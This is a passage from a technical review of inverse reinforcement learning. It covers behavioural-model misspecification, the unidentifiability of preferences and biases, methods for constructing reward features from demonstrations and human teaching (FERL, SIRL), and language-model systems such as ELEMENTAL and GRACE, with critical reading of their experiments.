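The inferred reward can be wrong even when the feature list is complete, because IRL also relies on a behavioural model, an assumption about how people turn their preferences into actions. One worry about using IRL to learn human values is that training an algorithm to predict actions accurately does little to ensure that it gets the preferences right. For example, a student might revise on 99 evenings and sit an exam on day 100. A model in which she revises purely for pleasure predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the exam but is slightly wrong about her plans may predict fewer days correctly.

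More detailed data would help here, since a student who skips every topic not on the syllabus probably cares about the exam. But the error can also grow with more data. Suppose someone has a week to write an important report and puts it off until the last day. With each day of delay, an algorithm that assumes people plan consistently assigns a lower probability to her caring about the report. An algorithm that accounts for people giving too much weight to immediate effort can infer that she cares about the report and is procrastinating.

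Skalse and Abate studied how wrong a behavioural model can be before IRL infers the wrong reward. Their analysis assumes a finite number of states and actions, and an algorithm that has observed enough to know the demonstrator's policy exactly. They also assume that the true reward is among those the algorithm can learn, which rules out missing features like the school. The errors they find would therefore remain even with a perfect feature list.

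They compared three common models of how a demonstrator chooses actions. In the optimality model, the demonstrator always takes a best action. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action grows exponentially with the total reward it can lead to. The third adapts the maximum entropy model to environments with random outcomes.

The Boltzmann model tolerates the most error. It leads to a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator has some chance of taking every action and takes the best ones most often. The optimality model tolerates no error. For the Boltzmann and maximum entropy models, a wrong guess about how noisy people's choices are does not affect how the learned reward ranks policies.

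None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong description of how the environment responds to actions. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that small mistakes of this kind would do little harm. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they used a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They proved that, however small the mistake, the learned reward is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one, a distance they regard as very large.

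Potential shaping explains why. If the demonstrator's discount factor matches the assumed one, the added terms cancel along a trajectory, leaving only a constant for the starting state. If the algorithm assumes γ₁ and the demonstrator uses γ₂, they leave a remainder:

(γ₁ − γ₂) Σ γ₂ᵗ Φ(sₜ₊₁)

With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, an immediate visit to a place where Φ is 1,000 adds 10 to the total. Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, this remainder can outweigh everything the demonstrator cares about.

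Skalse and Abate also prove that, for a wide class of behavioural models, a tiny error in the observed behaviour can correspond to a very large error in the reward. For example, a driver whose reward for route B is 0.01 higher than for route A takes B 50.25% of the time, and one whose reward for B is 0.01 lower takes it 49.75% of the time. A small sampling error would reverse the inferred preference. The distance measure ignores the strength of a preference, so it scores this reversal as a total failure, even though taking the wrong route would make little difference to either driver.

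These theorems therefore describe what could go wrong, and typical errors may be much smaller. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their distance is strict and that a narrower set of possible rewards might avoid some of the negative results. They add that the narrower set would have to contain the true reward, which brings back the risk of leaving something out.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes experiments in which Chan and colleagues found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that these errors shrink as the models improve. This suggests that work on modelling human biases is worthwhile even if no model is perfect.

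### Separating preferences from irrationality

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an algorithm cannot learn both people's preferences and their biases from the same recordings without further assumptions. The paper describes a person as a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The recordings show only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and for any reward there is some planner that produces exactly that behaviour.

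For a driver who always takes route B, Armstrong and Mindermann's framework allows explanations such as these:

- The driver wants to avoid the school and plans well.
- The driver wants to pass the school and always does the opposite of what would achieve this.
- The driver wants nothing in particular and takes route B out of habit.

Recordings from other towns do not help separate the first two explanations, because a planner −p that treats every reward as its opposite satisfies −p(−R) = p(R) in every environment.

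Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward. Reversing both adds almost nothing to the length. They also argue that an explanation most people would find reasonable is more complex than some of the absurd ones, such as one in which the planner ignores the reward. The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language.

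IRL assumes that people mostly pursue what they want, which rules out implausible cases such as a driver who reliably does what they hate. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that IRL works well on many well-specified problems, but they argue that this assumption cannot be inferred from the behaviour itself. They call it normative, and like a feature list, it is part of what engineers specify.

The assumption is uncontroversial for route choice, but less so for a smoker who says she wants to quit. She may value smoking, or she may be addicted and not value it. Both explanations can predict that she will keep buying cigarettes in many different circumstances. She may also prefer smoking and be mistaken about her own preferences. Records of her purchases do not settle which explanation is right, and a system designed to help her would act differently in each case.

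### Choosing among the rewards that remain

Many rewards can fit the same demonstrations, and recent work addresses which one to use. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, note that many methods pick one of these rewards and that the resulting behaviour often fails to generalise. Planning for the worst reward in the set is another option, but it can be too cautious and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli instead plan with the average of the rewards that fit, within certain limits on their size. A policy's expected total reward is linear in the reward function, so the policy that does best for the average reward also does best on average across the set.

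In the route example, the three pairs of weights that fitted the original data average 0.17 per minute and 0.33 per turn. If roadworks add 4 minutes to route B, the average reward still slightly favours B and predicts that 58% of drivers will take it. Averaging is a reasonable compromise for someone with no other information. But if the true weight is 0.5 per minute, only 27% will take route B, and the average reward favours the wrong route.

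The average also depends on which rewards go into it. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to every reward with values between −1 and 1, a popular choice, makes some behaviours more likely than others before anyone has observed anything. They construct alternatives that avoid this bias, but these add no information about which reward is true.

Other methods add assumptions about what the reward looks like. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* favours rewards that are sparse (mostly zero) or that combine only a few underlying patterns. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* considers a penalty on rewards that make actions look optimal when no demonstrator took them. This penalty is sensible if the demonstrators had good reasons for what they avoided, but it would have been wrong for the ground 13 metres ahead in Milton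 Keynes, where the recordings stopped. The paper notes that many rewards may remain even with such constraints.

### Building features from demonstrations

Several researchers have tried to construct the feature list itself from demonstrations. An early attempt extends a method from the Pittsburgh comparison, maximum margin planning. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2006), in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, add new features to it step by step:

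1. A planner finds the best path under the current cost.
2. A simple model, such as a regression tree, learns to distinguish places on the demonstrated path from places on the planned one.
3. The method adds the output of this model to the cost as a new feature, and the planner starts again.

Ratliff and colleagues applied the method to outdoor robots and walking robots. A regression tree checks a series of conditions on the available measurements, such as whether a slope is steep and the ground is rough, so it can find combinations that nobody listed. But Bobu and colleagues point out that somebody still has to engineer a relevant set of measurements, and that the method does much worse than later methods when the demonstrators are not experts.

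*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Levine, Popović and Koltun, uses logical rules to join the relevant features from a large collection of component features. On a highway, for example, it might combine "in the right lane" with "a car close ahead". The method fits the reward using every state, whereas Ratliff and colleagues train their classifiers only on the demonstrated path and the planned one. The finished reward can transfer to any environment in which the component features are well defined. Bobu and colleagues report that the method works well with discrete states, but that it doesn't suit continuous movement and works only if logical combinations can express the reward.

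Levine, Popović and Koltun later replaced their logical rules with a more flexible function in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, which learns how relevant each given feature is and how the features combine. Choi and Kim, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the logical combinations and used Bayesian statistics to find useful ones. Both methods start from features that somebody has defined. If "school" isn't one of them, either method might build a combination of turns and road type that predicts well in the first town, but it would fail in a town where the schools are on different kinds of road.

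Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generate the candidates by formula. They take each variable that describes the state, such as an angle or a speed, and add every square and every product of two variables. Matching the averages of these candidates ensures that the learner's states have the same mean and covariance as the demonstrator's. The method then chooses among the candidates:

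1. It estimates how common each state is in the demonstrations, and from this how probable each demonstrated trajectory is.
2. It measures how well each candidate, taken by itself, predicts these probabilities.
3. It keeps the best candidates and fits their weights with maximum entropy IRL.

The maximum entropy model links probability to reward, so it treats common behaviour as good. If all the demonstrations have the same value for a feature, for instance because every driver avoided the school, that feature cannot explain any difference between them, and the method has no basis for selecting it.

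A second paper, *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024), added products of three variables and tested simulated robots that walk, hop or run. The table combines the two papers' results. Each score is the total true reward a controller earned, so higher is better. The controllers were trained on learned rewards, except in the last column, where they were trained on the true reward.

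| Task | State variables only | Hand-picked features | Selected features | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −468 | −214 | −217 | −157 |
| CartPole | 8 | 93 | 455 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −500 | −500 | −135 | −74 |
| Hopper | 1,222 | 975 | 2,110 | 2,901 |
| Walker2d | 1,157 | 1,233 | 3,108 | 4,242 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,923 | 4,991 | 5,514 | 6,806 |
| Ant | 1,681 | 1,095 | 2,236 | 1,970 |

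The selected features did clearly better than the hand-picked ones on most tasks and about equally well on the pendulum. They also beat adversarial IRL with a neural reward on all four walking and running tasks, using 10 to 20 weights instead of 609 parameters. This is good evidence that an algorithm can choose features better than people can by trial and error. However, the researchers who proposed the method also chose the hand-picked features, and experienced engineers might have chosen better ones.

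CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, has 4 state variables and therefore 14 candidate features. With all 14, the score was only 115, compared with 455 for the selected features. Baimukashev and colleagues suspect that noise and accidental correlations lowered the score. If so, 14 features can be too many even with 200 demonstrations.

The conditions were still favourable. The state variables describe a small mechanical system almost completely, so a combination of them can represent whatever the task rewards. The demonstrations came from controllers trained on the true reward, not from people. In the second paper, the method also used trajectories from a barely trained controller, labelled as improbable, as examples of poor behaviour. On the running task, the learned reward had a correlation of 0.78 with the true one. We could not calculate this correlation for a person, because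 we don't know a person's true reward.

### Regularisation, varied environments and pretraining

In machine learning, the data always fit more than one explanation, and learning usually works anyway. Regularisers can help by favouring some explanations, varied environments by ruling out others, and pretraining by supplying features that have proved useful elsewhere. The successes in routing, driving and robotics used at least one of these.

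A regulariser helps if the true reward happens to be of the kind it favours. Skalse and Abate discuss the case in which the true reward is probably sparse. An algorithm that looks for a sparse reward then only has to distinguish between sparse rewards, which is easier. In the extreme case where only one event has any reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm.

The preference can also be wrong. When the school and the left turns always coincide, the data establish only that 4t + h = 2. A common regulariser keeps the sum of the squared weights small. With the weight for a minute fixed at 0.5, this gives weights of 0.47 for a turn and 0.12 for the school, mainly because route A has four turns and only one school. In the town without a school, the model predicts that 71% of drivers will take the slower route, hardly better than the 73% it predicted when the school was missing from the list.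 A regulariser that keeps the sum of the absolute weights small favours short lists, and here it gives the school a weight of zero.

Observing people in varied environments is more reliable because it adds information. Such environments are easy to find for route choice, since some schools are on roads without left turns. But Amin and Singh's strongest result requires a learner who can change how the environment works. Researchers who study what people value in a career or a friendship can't arrange the comparisons they need, and the considerations that matter may rarely occur separately.

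Pretraining makes omissions less likely. A network that has learned to recognise schools in photographs could provide "school" as a feature even if no designer thought of it. Learning the reward would still require evidence that drivers are avoiding the school and not the turns. Robometer started from a pretrained network, yet it scored the wrong drawer almost as highly as the right one. For this reason, Bobu and colleagues ask people to teach the robot each feature separately, before it learns how much weight to give it.

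## People teaching a robot the feature it lacks

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a table, and its reward has only two features, the cup's height above the table and its tilt. When the arm passes over a laptop, a person pushes it aside to keep the coffee away from the laptop. If the robot has to explain the push using only height and tilt, it will wrongly change the weight on one of them. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the robot should instead stop and ask the person to teach it a new feature. In this method, called FERL, the person gives one kind of data to teach the feature and another to teach its weight, whereas a demonstration has to convey both at once.

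### Noticing that a feature is missing

A robot can keep track of how likely each set of reward weights is and still go wrong here, because it only compares the sets with one another. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) argues that the robot should also check whether any of them explains what the person did. FERL does this with a number β in the maximum entropy model:

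P(τ) ∝ exp(β R(τ))

If β is high, people's behaviour follows the reward closely. If it is near zero, the reward explains almost nothing about their behaviour. For a push a, the robot estimates

β ∝ 1 / (‖a‖² − ‖a*‖²)

where a* is the most efficient push that would have had the same effect on the features. A sideways push leaves the cup's height and tilt as they were, so no push at all would have had the same effect. The features therefore explain none of the effort, and β is low. Below a threshold, the robot asks for help.

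This test can fail to detect a missing feature. If the person lifts the cup away from the laptop, the motion is also an efficient way to raise a cup, so β is high and the robot learns that the person likes the cup to be high. A clumsy push could cause the opposite error, where the robot asks for a new feature when none is missing. The FERL experiments measure what the robot learns after it asks, not how often it asks at the right moment.

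### Learning a feature from traces

To teach the new feature, the person places the gripper directly above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights. Each movement is a feature trace, a path along which the feature steadily decreases. A trace can provide information about states that a good demonstration would avoid, such as the gripper being directly above the laptop.

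The person doesn't have to put a number on any position. The robot assumes only that earlier positions on a trace have more of the feature than later ones. In the experiments that Bobu and colleagues later published, a trace had 31 states on average, which gives 465 ordered pairs. A small neural network φ learns to predict the order:

P(s above s′) = exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′))

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

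L = − Σ log P(s above s′) − λ Σ [log P(s above s′) + log P(s′ above s)]

The first sum runs over the ordered pairs. A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the network scores the earlier state 2 points higher than the later one, and 2.13 if it scores the earlier state 2 points lower. The second sum runs over pairs of starting points and pairs of end points from different traces, and it is smallest when both states in each pair have the same score. Without this second sum, the network could order the states within every trace correctly and still give the space above the laptop a score of 5 on one trace and 1 on another.

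Some features don't fit this pattern, because no steady path leads from their highest value to their lowest. For these, the person can state where a trace starts or ends as a percentage of the feature's full range.

### Fitting the new weight

The robot adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero and returns to the push that it could not explain. It bends the rest of its planned path τ smoothly to pass through the position the person pushed it to, which gives a corrected path τ_H. It then updates the weights:

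θ_new = θ − α (Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ))

Here Φ is the total of each feature along a path, α is the step size, and the weights θ are penalties. If the push reduces the total for closeness to the laptop from 12 to 4, and α is 0.1, the penalty on closeness rises from 0 to 0.8. The robot then plans a new path.

Bobu and colleagues update only the weight of the feature that changes most, because earlier research found that people find it easier to correct one feature at a time. After a lesson about the laptop, the feature that changes most is normally the new one, so the weights on height and tilt stay the same.

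The same procedure can build a reward from scratch. The person teaches the features one by one and then gives a few demonstrations. Maximum entropy IRL uses these demonstrations to fit the features' weights.

### What an expert could teach the arm

Bobu and colleagues tested six features on a physical robot arm with seven joints. These were height above the table, the cup's tilt, closeness to a laptop, closeness to a laptop placed where it had not been in the traces, closeness to a person, and passing over or between two objects. Someone who knew the algorithm recorded 20 traces for each of the simpler features and 40 for each of the more complex ones.

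The researchers compared each learned feature with a formula for the true one at 10,000 positions, many of them far from any trace. With ten traces, most of the learned features closely resembled the formula. Four traces were enough for height and closeness to the laptop. The feature for two objects had roughly the right shape but lacked detail.

The learned feature for closeness to a laptop still applies when somebody moves the laptop, because the network's inputs include the laptop's position. The researchers gave the network 27 coordinates for the arm's joints and the objects, and assumed that the robot knew where the objects were. If the inputs had left out the laptop's position, no number of traces could have taught the robot to avoid the laptop wherever somebody put it.

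When the network received both positions and the gripper's orientation, it picked up accidental correlations between them, so Bobu and colleagues trained each feature on one or the other. An automatic rule for choosing which to use was right in about 85% of experiments. The network learned the missing detail of the two-object feature once the researchers cut its inputs to the nine relevant coordinates.

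The researchers then compared FERL with deep IRL, in which a neural network learns the whole reward from demonstrations. In each of three tasks, the robot already had one relevant feature and one irrelevant one, but lacked a third that counted as much in the reward as the relevant one. The deep network also received the two known features. Its demonstrations were about twice as long as the traces, and the researchers chose them to be informative.

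FERL's reward was closer to the true reward than the deep network's at every amount of data. Its error fell with more traces, while the deep network's error showed no downward trend with more demonstrations. Paths planned with FERL's reward also scored better on the true reward.

When the person had to teach everything from scratch, FERL's advantage depended on the task. When only height mattered, deep IRL eventually learned a good reward and produced paths as good as FERL's. When height, the laptop and a person nearby all mattered, FERL did better with 30 traces and 3 demonstrations than deep IRL did with 30 demonstrations.

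This is good evidence that the kind of data matters, because both methods worked from the same coordinates. But the conditions suited FERL, because the researchers had defined the true reward as a weighted sum of features, the form FERL fits, and the teacher knew which feature was missing. Bobu and colleagues also accept that deep IRL might catch up if the person did the extra work of giving more demonstrations.

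### Twelve novices in a simulator

Twelve people with technical backgrounds who had not used FERL before taught three features with ten traces each. The pandemic prevented a study with the physical arm, so participants used a mouse to drag a simulated one. Their features were much closer in quality to those taught by experts than to those of an untrained network, and the difference from the experts' features was not statistically significant (p = 0.096).

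With one feature missing, the novices' features led to better rewards than deep IRL, even though the deep network learned from expert demonstrations on the physical arm. But an expert supplied the pushes that FERL used to set the feature's weight, so the novices taught only the feature itself. When the researchers built a whole reward from the novices' features, FERL no longer had a reliable advantage. The combined errors in several features seem to have cancelled the benefit of teaching them separately. Bobu and colleagues suspect that the mouse contributed to the problem, and several participants complained about it.

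The participants also knew what to teach, because the researchers described each feature and showed them a picture of it. The study therefore tested whether people can convey a given feature, not whether they would identify it themselves. Bobu and colleagues mention comfort as a feature a person might want to teach without knowing how. To give a trace for comfort, a person would have to move the arm steadily from the most comfortable position to the least, but comfort may also depend on speed, noise and who else is in the room.

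### Learning features from judgements of similarity

*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) begins with the objection to FERL that people may be unable to break down what matters to them into concepts they can teach one at a time. Its method gives a person the easier task of watching three robot movements and picking the two that are most alike. Someone who cares about keeping the cup low and away from the laptop may well pair two movements that do both, even if the movements look different.

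A neural network φ turns each movement into a short list of numbers, six in the experiments. For a similar pair A and P and an odd one out N, the loss is

max( ‖φ(A) − φ(P)‖² − ‖φ(A) − φ(N)‖² + m, 0 )

where m is a margin. Suppose that the margin is 1, the squared distance between A and P is 1, and the squared distance between A and N is 1.5. The loss is then 0.5, and it drops to zero once the squared distance between A and N is at least 2. Training repeats the calculation with A and P swapped, since neither has a special role. The robot later fits a reward on top of these numbers, using a person's choices between pairs of movements.

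The six numbers are unlabeled, and nobody decides in advance what they stand for. The same numbers can be used to represent the preferences of several people, or of one person on different days. For example, someone who wants the cup near the laptop and someone who wants it far away both need a feature for that distance.

In simulation, a program answered the questions using four true features. Given enough answers, the learned numbers predicted those features better than the alternatives did. For a simulated arm with 2,037 input numbers per movement, 100 answers were too few, but 1,000 gave clearly better rewards than the other methods.

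One of those alternatives was to learn the features from people's preferences, without asking about similarity. Starting from these features often worked worse than starting from a random network. Bobu and colleagues suggest this is because the network learned features that merely happened to correlate with people's choices. The same problem could affect any method that learns features and their weights from the same choices.

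The gain was much smaller with real people. Ten participants each answered 100 similarity questions about a scene with two relevant features, height and distance from the laptop. The resulting representation was about twice as good as a random network at predicting those features. It also led to more accurate rewards, including for a participant whose similarity answers the researchers had left out of training (p = 0.043).

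Some participants struggled when one pair matched in height and another in distance from the laptop. To answer, they had to decide which feature mattered more, so their judgements may have included some of the preferences the method tries to leave out. The researchers had also explained both features beforehand, and they concede that they almost "engineered" what the participants paid attention to. Even without that guidance, participants could reveal a feature through their answers only if the movements they were shown differed in it.

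### Asking about features that demonstrations neglect

Two papers from 2026 deal with a feature that is on the robot's list but that the demonstrations teach badly. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who concentrates on keeping a cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether the person is indifferent to the laptop or was too busy to attend to it. In their model, each feature has its own level of attention βᵢ:

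P(τ) ∝ exp( Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ) )

Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the demonstrations, so a person who cares a lot about a feature but pays no attention to it produces the same data as one who pays attention to it but doesn't care.

The method first uses a language model to remove features that the model classifies as irrelevant to the task. It then looks for features that vary widely across the demonstrations, compared with simulated demonstrators who either attend to the feature or ignore it. The robot then says, for example, that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. When it refits the weights, it assumes that the person attended to the laptop in the new demonstrations and to the other features in the old ones. The variation test provides little information if the layout kept a feature from changing much, for instance because the laptop stood at the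 far edge of the table.

Twelve people gave such demonstrations on a physical robot arm, under three conditions. The score is the true reward of the movements that the learned reward ranks highest, scaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| What the robot did before asking for demonstrations | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |

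Only naming the feature helped, and the gain was about 2% of the range. Much of this gain came from the robot's assumption about attention. When the researchers refitted the same demonstrations without this assumption, the score fell by 0.017. When they applied the assumption in all three conditions, the differences between the conditions were no longer significant. Naming the feature changed what people demonstrated, but it helped mainly because the robot could interpret the new demonstrations correctly.

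The second condition also matters for FERL, which relies on the person knowing which feature the robot lacks. After watching the robot's behaviour, participants often misidentified the neglected feature, even though the researchers had told them all four objectives. Someone who has just pushed the arm away from a laptop presumably knows why they did it, but it is harder to tell from a finished movement what the robot has failed to learn.

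In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person chooses between two movements instead of giving the extra demonstrations. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the pair of movements it expects to learn the most from. Most of its uncertainty now concerns the neglected features, so the two movements tend to differ in those.

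In simulation, this approach scored 13% higher than standard preference learning after five questions and 11% higher after ten. In a study with 12 people and ten questions per task, both the new starting point and an explanation of what to focus on improved the learned reward. The researchers told the robot which features had been taught well and which had been neglected, so the study's results don't include the effect of a wrong diagnosis. In simulation, wrongly marking a well-taught feature as neglected made the robot discard a good weight and have to relearn it.

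Answering questions was also physically easier than guiding the arm. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for the earlier study's demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for the questions and 24.2 for the demonstrations, a difference that could be due to chance. Different groups of people rated the two methods.

In simulations with one neglected feature, asking people to consider only that feature helped at first, but the score declined after more questions. Merker and colleagues explain that such answers contain no information about how the feature trades off against the others. One participant disliked the instruction for a similar reason and preferred to balance the features themselves.

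Both papers assume that a list of candidate features already exists, whether engineers wrote it, people taught it or a language model proposed it. If a participant had also cared about the robot's arm blocking their view of the screen, neither method could have generated a question about it, and the robot would have fit their choices using only the features on the list.

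## Language models that write or select reward features

Language models could suggest reward features that engineers left out, because their training text contains many descriptions of what people like and dislike. For example, a model asked what matters when a robot hands someone a cup might well answer that the arm should not block the person's view. Three recent systems combine language models with demonstrations. In ELEMENTAL, the model writes the features and IRL fits their weights. In GRACE, it writes the whole reward function as a program. In Masked IRL, it uses a person's instruction to identify the variables that don't matter.

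Eureka, an influential earlier system, used no demonstrations. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, Eureka gives a language model the simulator's source code and a task description. The model writes a reward program and improves it over several rounds, using a summary of how training went. Its rewards did better than those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. But the language model had to choose both the features and their weights, with no recorded behaviour to check them against.

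### ELEMENTAL: written features with fitted weights

Chen, Moorman and Gombolay (2025), in *ELEMENTAL*, argue that language models are good at identifying what matters in a task but poor at weighing one consideration against another. Their system therefore leaves the weights to IRL:

1. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, receives the simulator code that defines the state, a short description of the task, and pictures from a demonstration. It writes a Python function that computes features from the state.
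2. A version of maximum entropy IRL starts with equal weights, trains a controller, and adjusts the weights to bring the controller's feature averages closer to those in the demonstrations.
3. GPT-4o receives the average of each feature in the demonstrations and in the controller's behaviour, along with the fitted weights, and writes a new version of the function.

The system goes through these steps three times. Chen and colleagues tested it on nine simulated robot tasks, with five demonstrations each. The table shows five of the tasks, each scored on its own scale, where higher is better. Each score is the best of three runs.

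| Task | IRL without written features | Eureka | ELEMENTAL | ELEMENTAL without pictures | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" | 0.88 | 6.88 | 8.49 | 8.16 | 7.00 |
| Humanoid | 2.13 | 3.78 | 4.70 | 4.49 | 5.07 |
| Opening a cabinet | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Allegro robot hand | 0.01 | 11.12 | 22.97 | 18.52 | 23.70 |
| Quadcopter | −1.87 | −0.22 | −0.30 | −1.01 | −0.27 |

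Without the features written by the language model, IRL never opened the cabinet and barely moved the ant. This is strong evidence that such features can make IRL work on tasks where it otherwise fails. ELEMENTAL also beat Eureka on eight of the nine tasks, with an average improvement of 42.3%. That average counts one task as a 100% improvement because Eureka never produced a working program for it. Without that task, the average is about 35%.

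The comparison with Eureka changes several things at once, because ELEMENTAL also receives demonstrations and pictures and runs about two and a half times as long. Chen and colleagues did not test engineer-written features with weights fitted by the same IRL method. That test would have shown how GPT-4o's features compare with hand-specified ones.

The pictures helped more on some tasks than on others. Without them, the robot never opened the cabinet, but the ant performed only slightly worse. On CartPole, pictures of a failed attempt led to a higher score than pictures of a good one (269 against 234), so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

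### One revision of the humanoid's features

For a humanoid that should run as fast as possible, GPT-4o first wrote three features: forward velocity, uprightness and heading. IRL fitted their weights, and GPT-4o received these results:

| Feature | Demonstrations | Trained controller | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward velocity | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.693 |
| Uprightness | 0.94 | 0.99 | −0.107 |
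| Heading | 0.91 | 0.99 | −0.201 |

The controller was slower than the demonstrator and more upright. Its runs ended after 691 steps on average, compared with 1,000 in the demonstrations. GPT-4o had divided the velocity by 10, with a comment describing that number as arbitrary. In the revised function, it removed this division, rescaled the other two features, and added the size of the sideways velocity. After another round of IRL, the controller's forward velocity rose from 4.0 to 5.0 in the original units, compared with 5.7 in the demonstrations. Its runs lasted 932 steps.

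Chen and colleagues emphasize the new sideways feature, but the change of scale may have mattered as much. ELEMENTAL makes the absolute values of the weights sum to 1, so a feature with very small values can have only a small influence on the reward. The example does not show which of the changes helped.

The feedback did not measure sideways movement because the first function had no feature for it. The numbers showed only that the fit was poor, so GPT-4o had to guess what to add. A function can also fit well while missing a feature, as with the drivers who avoided a school in the first town. This kind of feedback would then give no reason to look for the missing feature.

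All four features in the final version are entries in the simulator's state, apart from rescaling and dropping a sign. The simulator's designers had already included numbers for how upright the humanoid is and how well it faces the right way, so GPT-4o only had to recognise which entries mattered for running. Engineers also supplied the task description, general advice on writing features, and, for tasks like opening the cabinet, four frames that robotics experts had picked from the demonstration. The demonstrations came from trained controllers, not from people.

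### Whether GPT-4o remembered the answers

The simulator's tasks and rewards were public before GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the ant task in three ways to see whether the system relied on memory. These are the average scores over three runs:

| Version of the task | Eureka | ELEMENTAL |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.44 | 6.80 |
| State variables in reverse order | 4.11 | 7.40 |
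| Weaker gravity | 2.94 | 4.35 |
| Running backwards | 3.51 | 7.41 |

The paper suggests that Eureka scored lower on the altered tasks because GPT-4o had memorised the original reward. But Eureka's scores typically varied by two or three points between runs, so the small drop after reversing the variables could easily be chance.

ELEMENTAL's results show that IRL can adjust the weights to a changed task. They are weaker evidence of whether GPT-4o can find an unfamiliar feature, because the same features matter in all four versions. For example, making an ant run backwards requires a different sign on the velocity weight, which IRL can learn from the demonstrations.

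Reversing the variables also does little to disguise a well-known task. In *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025) garbled familiar programming and mathematics problems until a person could no longer read them. Language models still solved some of these, but the researchers did not see this with problems published after the models' training data ended.

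A stricter test would hide the variable names. In *When Names Disappear* (2025), researchers replaced the names in computer programs and asked language models to predict the programs' output. Accuracy fell by double digits for nearly all the models, although the programs still did the same thing. The researchers argue that familiar names help a model retrieve memorised answers. Chen and colleagues did not try ELEMENTAL with the names removed, so a name like "heading" may have supplied some of the information that a hand-specified feature would. Models newer than GPT-4o would probably write better features, but their training data may also include more published rewards.

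### GRACE: reward functions written as programs

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, set out to recover a reward from demonstrations without describing the task to the language model. Their system, which Apple researchers first published in October 2025, works as follows:

1. The language model sees some expert trajectories and writes several reward functions in Python.
2. The system scores each function by how well it separates expert states from other states, which initially come from an untrained agent.
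3. The model receives one of the better functions together with states that the function scored badly, and writes a corrected version. The system keeps the best functions and repeats this step, for up to 100 generations.
4. If necessary, the system trains an agent on the best reward, adds the agent's behaviour to the non-expert examples, and returns to the search.

The score of a reward function r is

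f(r) = E_expert[log D(s)] + E_other[log(1 − D(s))], where D(s) = exp r(s) / (exp r(s) + π(a | s))

D(s) is the estimated probability that state s came from the expert, and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's policy takes action a in state s. If π(a | s) is 0.2, a reward of 2 gives a D(s) of 0.97, and a reward of −3 gives 0.20. The formula comes from adversarial IRL, the method used for the Shanghai taxis. A program can't be improved by following a gradient, as a neural network can, so GRACE has a language model edit the program's text. Unlike Eureka, GRACE doesn't use the true reward to choose between candidates.

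Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on BabyAI, a collection of grid worlds in which an agent follows instructions such as fetching a coloured ball. They compared it with GAIL, an earlier adversarial method whose reward is a neural network. GRACE learned from 8 expert trajectories per level, and GAIL from 2,000. The table shows the success rates of agents trained on each reward. The researchers designed the last three levels themselves, so that the language model could not have seen them.

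| Level | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to a door | 74% | 37% | 99% |
| Open two doors in order | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 9% | 1% | 9% |
| Swap two balls between rooms (new) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training on GRACE's reward programs can work better than training on the true reward, because the true reward arrives only on success, while a program can also reward progress towards it. GRACE's lead over GAIL is harder to interpret because GAIL worked from images, whereas GRACE's programs read a grid of numbers giving the type and colour of the object in every cell.

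The new levels are the best test of memorisation, but two of them are uninformative because agents hardly ever succeeded even with the true reward. On the third, agents succeeded less than half as often with GRACE's reward as with the true reward. The new levels also used BabyAI's existing objects and colours, so only the combinations were unfamiliar.

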